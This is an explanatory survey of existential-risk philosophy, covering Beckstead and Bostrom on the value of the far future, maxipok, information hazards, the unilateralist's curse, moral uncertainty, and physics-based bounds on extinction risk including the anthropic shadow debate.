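Beckstead argued for Period Independence by imagining that world leaders decide to build a defence against asteroids, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people from an inaccessible part of the universe planted life on Earth, and that great numbers of them have already had wonderful lives. Beckstead thought it would be unreasonable for the leaders to care less about the asteroid defence because of this discovery. He supported Temporal Impartiality with an example from Parfit, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child later steps on it. A discount rate of 5% a year makes the injury over a hundred times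 less bad if it happens in 110 years rather than in 10, which Beckstead found very implausible.

These assumptions are compatible with theories that total utilitarians reject. Under one such theory, a life makes the world better only if its quality exceeds some threshold. Someone who holds that theory can accept Beckstead's case without accepting that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion very happy people.

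He gave humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it did, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Humanity's expected future is then at least 10 billion years. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million would therefore add at least 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries, while making the present century go twice as well would add the value of one century.

Nearly all of that advantage comes from the 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years. If only the 1% chance of a billion years counts, the expected future is 10 million years and the same reduction in risk adds only ten expected years. Doubling the value of the present century would then be ten times better. Beckstead recognised that the argument depends on small probabilities of enormous gains. He examined a view he called fanaticism, which holds that any chance of an infinitely good outcome beats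 any finite good. He argued that rejecting fanaticism means giving up other principles that seem obvious, and he admitted that he had no solution. He did not claim great confidence in his main thesis, arguing only that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

### Trajectory changes

Beckstead also disagreed with Bostrom about the implications. He separated the benefits of an action into three kinds. Proximate benefits are the fairly predictable, short-run ones, such as a child's restored sight. An action can also speed up development, so that the world reaches the same point sooner, or change the world's trajectory, the general path along which civilisation develops. Edison mostly sped up development by inventing the light bulb, because someone else would have invented it later. The framers of the US Constitution changed a trajectory, because a different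 group could easily have written a different document, and theirs is hard to amend.

An existential catastrophe is the most extreme trajectory change, but smaller changes could also last. A shift in moral values, for example, might make the whole future better by one hundredth or one millionth. Bostrom had argued that reducing existential risk matters more than faster progress or proximate benefits, but he had not compared it with these smaller changes, which might be much easier to achieve. In a shorter essay the same year, *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) concluded that Bostrom's reasoning strongly supports improving humanity's long-term potential but does not single out reducing existential risk as the best way to do it.

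This greatly widened the choice of causes. Someone trying to improve the trajectory might work on something narrow, such as tracking asteroids, or something with broad effects that are hard to foresee, such as improving education. Ordinary good works also became candidates again, because they may speed up development and so affect existential risk. In one rough calculation, Beckstead supposed a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers this century, a 1% chance that it leads to a major nuclear war and a 1% chance that such a war causes extinction. If getting through the century a year faster lowers the danger of war by 1%, the risk of extinction falls by 1 in 100 million. Since he took the expected length of the future to be 10 billion years, that reduction adds an expected 100 years of civilisation. He granted that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years.

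Beckstead came to see reducing suffering on factory farms as less important relative to other goals, because he expected it to have little effect on the far future. He also suggested that saving lives in poor countries may have substantially smaller ripple effects than saving lives in rich ones. A donor who followed that reasoning could reach the opposite of GiveWell's conclusion about where to give.

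### People who may never exist

Almost all the value in these calculations comes from the lives of people who have not been born and may never be. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway, so the happy lives that extinction would prevent do not count as a loss.

Bostrom considered the person-affecting view in 2003. If nobody now alive survives long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people, or 240 billion years in total. He conceded that a loss of this size is comparable to other continuing tragedies such as poverty and disease. Someone with this view would have to work out where they personally could do most good, and reducing existential risk would not automatically be the best choice.

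He then tried to show that the stakes could still be astronomical. He argued that technology forecasts have such a poor record that nobody should put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension within our lifetimes below about 1%. People now alive might therefore live for billions of subjective years. The argument also assumes that extra resources keep improving a person's life at the same rate, and he admitted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people of modest means. If both assumptions hold, the future is again overwhelmingly important, but the speed of technological progress matters too, because people now alive would benefit only if they lived to see the result. They would need to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

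Beckstead argued against the view that adding a happy person does not improve the world. The main argument for this view assumes that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because someone who never exists cannot be worse off. Beckstead replied with Parfit's case of a child who would live for a few years in pain that nobody could fully relieve. The same premises imply that conceiving this child would not make the world worse, which hardly anyone can accept. They give no reason to count miserable lives against an outcome while counting happy ones for nothing, as defenders of the view may want to do.

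A moderate version counts possible people at a reduced weight. Beckstead thought this would make little difference unless the weight were very small. In his example, a weight of one tenth cuts the hundredfold advantage of reducing extinction risk to tenfold, and a weight of one hundredth eliminates it.

Beckstead also looked for an argument that avoided the dispute. In an essay on FHI's website, he started from ordinary resource conservation, where it is clearly important that future generations live well, and this importance seems to grow in proportion to their number. He said in an online discussion that this version of the astronomical waste argument needs one fewer premise, because it does not depend on the value of creating extra people. The analogy supports improving the lives of later people more directly than it supports preventing extinction. It also reveals a problem with the strict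 person-affecting view, which gives almost no reason to conserve anything for the distant future because, as Parfit had shown, such decisions change who is later born.

### Bostrom on superintelligence in 2026

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) worked out what the person-affecting view implies for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* first compared launching it now with never launching it. Bostrom assumed that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

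The threshold depends heavily on the assumed medical benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The 97% figure comes from a model in which the only alternative to launching is never launching, so it doesn't mean that anyone should launch at that risk.

Bostrom found that delay was often worthwhile if researchers could use the time to make the technology safer. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, while with a starting risk of 20% it is about eight months. In more detailed models, he often found it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because he expected safety work to go fastest once researchers had the actual system to study.

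In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom had not abandoned his earlier argument. He had said in 2003 that speed matters more if only existing people count, and in a footnote to the new paper he cited *Astronomical Waste* as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint. He left the impersonal analysis for later, and warned in the forum version that it might never get done. In the paper's online discussion, he appears to have replied that he would not argue for the person-affecting stance as the correct one. The 97% figure therefore leaves out nearly everything he had earlier said was at stake.

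### Futures that contain suffering

Brian Tomasik and other suffering-focused writers question Bostrom's premise that future lives will be worth living. If the misery in a larger future outweighs the good, the astronomical number of possible lives is a reason to fear humanity's expansion.

Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that his definition of a bang assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. In 2003 he called this premise weak, meaning that it assumes little. People commonly think that even present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably also secure at least minimally good conditions for its members. But being able to provide those conditions does not guarantee that it would. Bostrom himself allowed that if a copied mind seized power, the result could be "worse than worthless".

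In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi considered the view that goodness has an upper limit, which a happy civilisation in a single solar system might nearly reach, while badness has no limit. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If someone devoted all of them to producing suffering, the result would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a probability of this outcome slightly above 1 in 10²² would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi did not endorse that conclusion, but took it as a difficulty for the idea of an upper limit.

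A less extreme position says that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, while adding a miserable one makes it worse. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks the long-run future can be overwhelmingly important even on this view, though the case in *What does the future ask of us?* depends on a further assumption. The stakes could stay high because a long future might contain enormous numbers of miserable lives, and preventing them would matter a great deal.

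People who give priority to suffering can accept Bostrom's argument about how much is at stake in the far future without sharing his goal of preventing extinction. Beckstead credited Tomasik with pointing out that the case for thinking about the long run appeals to people with different views of what is valuable. If humanity is likely to survive anyway, improving its institutions and values could reduce future suffering without anyone having to decide whether survival is good. But that compromise leaves open whether to spend money on preventing extinction, and nobody can measure how much happiness or misery the far future will hold.

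### Whether anyone can predict the effects

A donor may agree that the far future is valuable and still doubt that anyone can influence it. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves defends longtermism, the later name for the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. But in *The Case for Longtermism*, she calls the difficulty of affecting the very far future the most serious objection. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill claimed to reach the longtermist conclusion from a much broader set of moral views than Bostrom or Beckstead had used. Their argument still needed actions whose effects last, so relaxing the moral premises does not solve the problem.

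Beckstead found existential risk attractive as a target partly because extinction is permanent, so someone who prevents it need not know what later generations will do with their time. He also argued that people can change the risk. Scientists put the chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in a given century at about one in a million. Astronomers have located the vast majority of large asteroids near the Earth, and people could probably deflect one on course to hit. Beckstead also mentioned disease surveillance, underground bunkers and cuts in nuclear arsenals, but did not estimate how much any of them had reduced the risk.

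Humanity may survive one danger, but if later centuries stay dangerous, another catastrophe will probably end it long before a billion years have passed. David Thorstad later modelled this problem. Beckstead accepted that a long future requires humanity to reach a state in which the risk per century is extremely small.

Smaller trajectory changes are harder to predict. Beckstead wrote that nobody could have foreseen the lasting effects of Jesus's life, and he recommended indirect methods such as improving education and political institutions. These may well be worthwhile, but a donor has little way of knowing whether their effects will last a thousand years or even be beneficial. This is a practical reason to prefer Bostrom's narrower target, although Beckstead was right that the value of the future alone does not justify this preference.

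### The challenge to maxipok

MacAskill returned to Beckstead's objection at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argued that even an abundant future could be a moral catastrophe, because only a narrow range of futures would be truly excellent. MacAskill and Assadi then argued directly against maxipok.

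*Beyond Existential Risk* splits the expected value of an action into two parts. The existential impact is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by how good the future would otherwise be. The trajectory impact is the change in how good a surviving future would be, multiplied by the probability of surviving. The paper's example is a world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but lock in authoritarian control, making every later period 5% less valuable. If the future without it is worth 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. The world government does more harm than good, but maxipok favours it because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

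Bostrom had answered Beckstead on this point in 2013, saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best possible path over time. If so, a 5% loss would not last, and reaching a good enough starting point would be nearly all that mattered.

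MacAskill and Assadi doubted that civilisations would converge in this way. A dictator who never aged might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep his present aims. They also considered whether the best uses of resources might be more than a thousand times better than almost all other likely uses, which would make any future short of the best nearly worthless by comparison. They were undecided about this, but noted that different groups might divide up space. If only half of the groups used their share in the best way, the future would have about half its possible value, and a shift in the shares would matter without being an existential catastrophe.

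In reply to the objection that small changes fade, they argued that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, keeping backups and checking later versions against the original. The first division of space could also last if star systems prove easier to defend than to attack. They thought such permanent arrangements were at least as likely this century as extinction, though this is a judgement about technologies that do not yet exist. They recommended giving attention to any event in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

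In the EA Forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, a commenter defended Bostrom's rule. The commenter suggested that most permanent arrangements with predictable effects would either matter little or leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and that the second kind would be existential catastrophes by definition. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as an equal division of space between good and bad civilisations, but thought the rule could still guide many decisions. If so, maxipok already covers most of the cases that worry MacAskill and Assadi. Its usefulness then depends on how many permanent changes would have middling effects, like the 5% loss under the world government, and neither side has historical cases on a large enough scale to show this.

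## Concepts for acting under deep uncertainty

Someone who accepts that reducing existential risk matters most still has to decide what to fund, what to publish and which technologies to support, often without knowing whether a choice will raise or lower the risk. Between 2002 and 2014, Bostrom and his colleagues at FHI proposed several concepts to help with such decisions. They offered distinctions and simple models, and collected no data.

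### Crucial considerations

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a lecture at an effective altruism conference in Oxford, Bostrom (2014) described a crucial consideration as an idea or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct one's efforts, rather than adjust it slightly. His example was a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away to travel faster, and then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The sums about water no longer matter, because the hiker may be walking in the wrong direction.

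He called a series of crucial considerations that point in opposite directions a "deliberation ladder". One of his examples was whether to give more money to nanotechnology, and he took some of its steps from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because terrorists and armies could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
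3. Fund it, because someone will develop it anyway and responsible people should get there first.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead and more money would leave them less time to prepare.
5. Fund it as soon as possible, because nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way. A project that starts earlier has further to go, so it allows more time for preparation.
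6. Oppose funding, because superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology but nanotechnology could not remove those of superintelligence. Nanotechnology should therefore come later.
7. Don't oppose it, because a small group can hardly change national funding, and would alienate the scientists it might otherwise persuade to add safeguards.

Bostrom saw no clear reason to think that the ladder ends there. Each conclusion seemed sound until the next consideration reversed it, so anyone who must decide today has reason to be less confident in the latest conclusion than the argument for it suggests. Waiting for the ladder to end also has consequences, since other people will keep funding the technology in the meantime.

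He thought utilitarians were especially likely to face this problem. Billions of people have tried to raise families and learned from the results, but nobody has any experience of improving the next billion years. He suggested that even a secretary who makes Oxford's computer science department slightly more efficient by setting up a mailing list might make the world worse in expectation by speeding up AI.

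Chess players face a similar difficulty because they can't calculate every line to the end of the game. They look some moves ahead and then judge the position by rough signs such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king. Bostrom wanted "signposts" of this kind for the long-run future that people can easily recognise and can be fairly sure are good or bad. Maxipok was too abstract to use by itself. Peace, international cooperation and the growth of effective altruism looked good to him, but he found it very hard to say whether faster economic growth was good or bad.

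His advice for the meantime was to avoid irreversible actions, fund more analysis, and change plans only partway when a new argument seems to change everything. He also favoured building up society's ability to think about such questions wisely. He admitted he had no crisp answer, and he gave no rule for how far to change a plan or when to stop analysing. A funder can't count the considerations nobody has yet discovered, so the compass and the chessboard remain only analogies.

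### Differential technological development

Several steps on the nanotechnology ladder concern the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 Bostrom argued that governments probably cannot prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but may be able to change how soon it arrives and what arrives before it. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, and called this differential technological development. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

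The proposal assumes that bans will sometimes be broken and that the violations matter. An imperfect ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be good enough, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. The proposal also assumes that whoever adopts the policy has enough influence to change the order in which technologies are developed, which Bostrom conceded depends on who "we" are.

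The hardest requirement is to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of vaccinated ones. A funder judging the project by its purpose would have had little reason to slow it.

Bostrom's own recommendations changed. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and help people build defences against nanotechnology. He also saw a strong case for promoting information technology as vigorously as possible. By 2014 he wanted computer hardware to progress more slowly and AI to arrive a little later than it otherwise would, so that people had more time to prepare. Differential technological development still relied on best guesses about one technology at a time, and there was no method for calculating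 whether a particular grant would help defenders more than attackers.

### Information hazards

Slowing a dangerous technology can mean keeping knowledge from spreading. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He distinguished six ways in which information can carry such a risk:

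| Type | What people learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen |
| Idea | A general possibility | That nuclear fission could power a bomb |
| Attention | Which known idea is worth pursuing | A debate about defending against viruses, which suggests to attackers that viruses are promising weapons |
| Template | An example to copy | A bad role model |
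| Signalling | Something about the sender | Academics avoid an important topic because it attracts cranks and would make them look foolish |
| Evocation | A feeling or reaction that the wording stirs up | A vivid account of an event that would have no such effect in dry prose |

Bostrom also sorted the hazards by their effects. A country's military research may strengthen its enemies once they copy it. Information can also damage a market. If customers know the results of their genetic tests and insurers do not, the people at highest risk will buy the most health insurance. Premiums then rise and healthier people drop out. "Development hazards" come from general progress in a field, as when basic physics made nuclear weapons possible. The trivial hazards include spoiling a film by revealing how it ends.

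The list runs from film endings to hydrogen bombs, so it can help people notice a risk but not decide whether to keep quiet. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He thought that in many cases the best response is to do nothing. He warned that secrecy has often served insiders and that suppression can backfire. For example, Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which he considered rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also accepted that research on existential risk might do more harm than good by drawing attention to dangerous possibilities, though he preferred to believe otherwise.

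Scientific journals were dealing with the problem before Bostrom named it. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help in making biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that others could easily misuse. The screening seldom led them to withhold anything. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), US policy since 1985 had offered only open publication or classification. Editors who received papers that could help someone make a virus more harmful or transmissible almost always published them in full, usually after asking for more details about safety and security.

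### The unilateralist's curse

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. For example, one journal editor's caution about publishing a paper achieves little if another journal prints it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed that this leads to too much action even when everyone wants only the common good, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), which they had circulated as a working paper in 2013.

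In their model, each of N agents can carry out an initiative whose true value is V. Nobody knows V, so each agent relies on an estimate, which equals V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. When V is negative, each agent wrongly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of the N agents acts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

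Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts only if their error is above +1, which has a probability of 16%. The probability that five agents all hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the probability that at least one acts is 58%. With 20 agents, it rises to 97%. In one of the paper's examples, 20 countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and one goes ahead although the other 19 decide against it.

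The probability depends heavily on whether the agents' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty report and made the same error, it would still be 16%. Real experts share much of their evidence, so the true figure for five of them will often lie between 16% and the figure for independent errors.

The curse also works in reverse. If any one member can block an initiative, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can, the group will block too many good ones.

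Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity". People in this situation should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They can do this in three ways:

- They can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding, although this may be impractical when the information itself is dangerous.
- They can each demand a higher estimate before acting, as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than they think the item is worth. If initiatives are on average neutral and their values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, four agents would carry out an initiative worth −1 about 9% of the time, instead of 50%. They would still carry out one worth +1 about 94% of the time.
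- They can keep their own opinions but let the group decide. A majority vote among five agents would cut the 58% chance of a mistake to 3%. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would cut it to 16%.

American microbiologists took the third approach in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. Asilomar shows that scientists can restrain themselves collectively, but it is no evidence that the paper influenced policy, because it took place decades before anyone had described the curse.

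The principle could also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so an imaginary vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that universal conformity might not have improved history overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as an admission that the historical record does not support them.

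"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies to the objection that people who acted alone have often done good. People may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones such as Thomas Austin, who imported rabbits to Australia in 1859 and started a plague. Scholars in the past may also have been so deferential that the curse, which makes acting alone too common, moved them towards a better level of dissent. And Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, could have imagined a vote that included outsiders. This last reply concedes too much, because anyone who wants to act alone can imagine voters who agree with them.

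The principle is also in tension with Bostrom's 2002 view that one powerful state might have to act alone in using force to control nanotechnology. If several states could each launch an attack, the one most alarmed by the danger would be the most likely to do so, whether or not it was right.

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at FHI, accepted the model but thought that existing institutions often deal with the problem. His *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong thought people should worry about the curse with rare but extreme risks, weak regulation and new technologies, where such checks are missing. This limit is sensible, and the principle still applies to most of the dangers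 that concerned FHI.

Researchers have developed the concept of the unilateralist's curse further than they have crucial considerations or differential technological development. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* include a 2012 report by Armstrong on how identical agents would behave when facing the curse. Lewis and colleagues studied it experimentally in a 2024 preprint, *It Only Takes One*. One of their experiments was an economic game, which Baldava has rebuilt as a computer simulation in *Unilateralist*.

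### Moral uncertainty

People can be unsure about values as well as facts. In the blog post *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, Bostrom (2009) asked what a person should do if they are unsure whether total or average happiness matters. He imagined an action that adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2 units, as could happen if someone creates a happy person who is less happy than everyone else.

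One answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option gets a score for how worthwhile it is under each moral theory, and the person multiplies each score by their confidence in that theory and adds up the results. For someone with 30% confidence in total happiness and 70% in average happiness, the action scores 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 2 = +0.1, so it is worth doing. But this treats a unit of total happiness as equal to a unit of average happiness. If a unit of average happiness counts ten times as much, the score falls to −12.5. Neither theory includes an exchange rate between the two units, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists.

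*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is a book-length defence of this approach. One proposed remedy is to rescale the scores so that they vary by the same amount under every theory, which gives the theories equal influence. But adding an option nobody would choose can change the scale, and therefore which of the other options scores highest.

Expected choiceworthiness can also give too much weight to extreme theories. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) described a theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who thought this theory very unlikely might still have to organise their life around it. This resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff determines a decision.

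Bostrom's alternative, which he first suggested in 2006 and developed with Ord, was an imaginary parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise with a small minority. Bostrom's example was a person with 90% confidence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, who might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risk. He called the model a metaphor, and did so again in 2014.

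Newberry and Ord compared the methods using the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She has 40% confidence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, and 10% that the welfare of all animals does. She has the remaining 20% in a rule against eating pork.

- If she follows her most probable theory, she eats the pork pie.
- If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats linguine with clams, which has a 50% chance.
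- A parliament would probably choose lentil curry. It is few delegates' first choice, but none of them strongly objects to it.

Expected choiceworthiness would probably favour the curry too, though the example doesn't give the strength of each theory's objections, so neither result is certain.

The parliament never has to compare scores across theories, because a theory's power depends only on its number of delegates. But its votes can form a cycle. If three equally probable theories rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Treating all of life's choices as one enormous decision would avoid the inconsistency, but nobody could work out the answer.

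Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019) expressed the bargaining mathematically. For each option, the method calculates the gain under each theory over a "disagreement point", the outcome if bargaining fails. It raises each gain to the power of the person's confidence in that theory, multiplies the results and selects the option with the highest product. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 100 doesn't change the ranking, so the method needs no exchange rate between theories.

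In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, while option B scores 0.7 on both. With 80% confidence in the first theory and comparable scales, A has the higher expected choiceworthiness, by 0.8 to 0.7. If the disagreement point is zero for both theories, bargaining selects B, because the product of A's scores is zero. The result depends on the disagreement point, however, and moral theories don't hold real talks whose breakdown would determine it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered using the worst available result for each theory, a lottery between the theories' favourite options, or doing nothing. They tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The moral parliament now has formal versions, but philosophers have not agreed on its rules.

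Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant examined the practice of dividing donations among charities in proportion to one's confidence in the moral theories that recommend them. They report that philanthropists already use something like this method to distribute billions of dollars, although no account of moral uncertainty that philosophers had proposed supported it.

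## Estimating extinction risk from physics and the historical record

An expected-value calculation requires a probability, but the probability of human extinction cannot be estimated from past frequency because humanity has never gone extinct. Researchers at FHI and elsewhere therefore looked for upper limits on the probability. If the limit for a particular danger is low enough, a donor who does not know the actual probability can still set that danger aside and turn to another.

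Life on Earth has lasted for nearly 4 billion years, but this does not by itself show that events that sterilise whole planets are rare. As Bostrom had pointed out, observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however rare such planets were. Philosophers call this kind of bias, in which some outcomes leave nobody to observe them, an observation selection effect.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

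The problem became practical around 2000, when physicists were preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth in one of three ways:

- They might create a black hole that swallowed the planet.
- They might create a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself.
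- They might cause vacuum decay, in which space drops to a lower energy state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light.

Physicists replied that similar collisions already occur in nature without causing a disaster. Cosmic rays strike the Moon with more energy than any collider can produce, and they have not destroyed it. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this argument against the risk of vacuum decay in 1983.

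*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, worked through the most cautious calculations in the Brookhaven safety report. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a strangelet disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon over its lifetime. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, they would have made about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. The Moon's survival is strong evidence against a near-certain disaster, but hardly any evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

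### The date of Earth's formation

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to set a limit on extinction risk that selection effects could not distort. For most disasters, they looked at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. Astronomers can still detect the pull of the normal masses of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune, so none of these planets has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Many stars have survived for over 10 billion years.

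This doesn't work for vacuum decay. The bubble travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see another star's destruction before dying in the same event. For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

If vacuum decay strikes a region of space once every τ years on average, the region survives to time t with probability e^(−t/τ). Tegmark and Bostrom took a published estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date and multiplied it by this probability. If τ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early, because few regions last long enough for later planets to form. Earth's late formation would then be surprising. The calculation does not depend on how long intelligent life takes to evolve, provided that this time does not depend on when the planet formed.

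They ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence, and rounded the second limit to one catastrophe per billion years. According to the Brookhaven report, natural collisions would set off such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. They therefore put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year and called it "reassuringly small".

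In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005), Kent objected that the survival factor makes sense only for a disaster that can also strike before a planet exists. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed, so Earth's formation date is not evidence about the risk from asteroids. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him for spotting loopholes in their first version, and their extended paper uses the formation date only for vacuum decay.

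Kent's other criticisms are harder to answer. He pointed out that under the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions, the factor of 1,000 falls to 10, which would raise the limit for colliders to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He also argued that a risk of 10⁻¹² a year is not reassuring when the loss includes everyone alive and all future generations, since regulators apply much stricter standards to radiation.

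### The anthropic shadow

Insurers and geologists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and giant eruptions from how often they have happened. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this method systematically underestimates the risk of any disaster that could have prevented observers from existing. A LessWrong post on the paper, *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, explains that the closer a disaster is to the present, the smaller it must have been for people to be here now. The "shadow" is the resulting lack of large, recent disasters in the record, which can make the world look as if it is becoming safer.

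The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković had already published the basic model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). It covers one period of history in which a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. Ćirković set P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also remain on the 500 planets without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. In general, the probability of a past eruption given survival is PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

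The true probability, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times the 1 in 11 that survivors would estimate. As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

### The case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic of the shadow argument but not its conclusion. Thomas points out that the argument leaves out the evidence from human survival, which is more likely if eruptions are rare.

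Now suppose people have lived through 11 periods, found one eruption, and want to know whether P is 1/2 or 1/11, with Q still at 0.1.

- Surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times as likely if P is 1/11.
- Among survivors, finding exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if P is 1/2. This is the shadow effect.
- Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by 281 ÷ 3.9, or about 72 to 1.

Someone who counted eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses would also get 72 to 1. The two effects always cancel because, once people know there were k eruptions, the chance that all of them were survivable is Qᵏ whatever P is, so it is no evidence about P.

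Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose existence never depended on it. She can clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts about the planet, so they should reach the same estimate.

Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had made a similar objection using Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, and survives the first shot. If survival were no evidence of which gun was picked, the player would have no reason to keep the same gun for the next round. But always keeping it gives about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for always switching. A commenter who defended the anthropic shadow later withdrew the defence.

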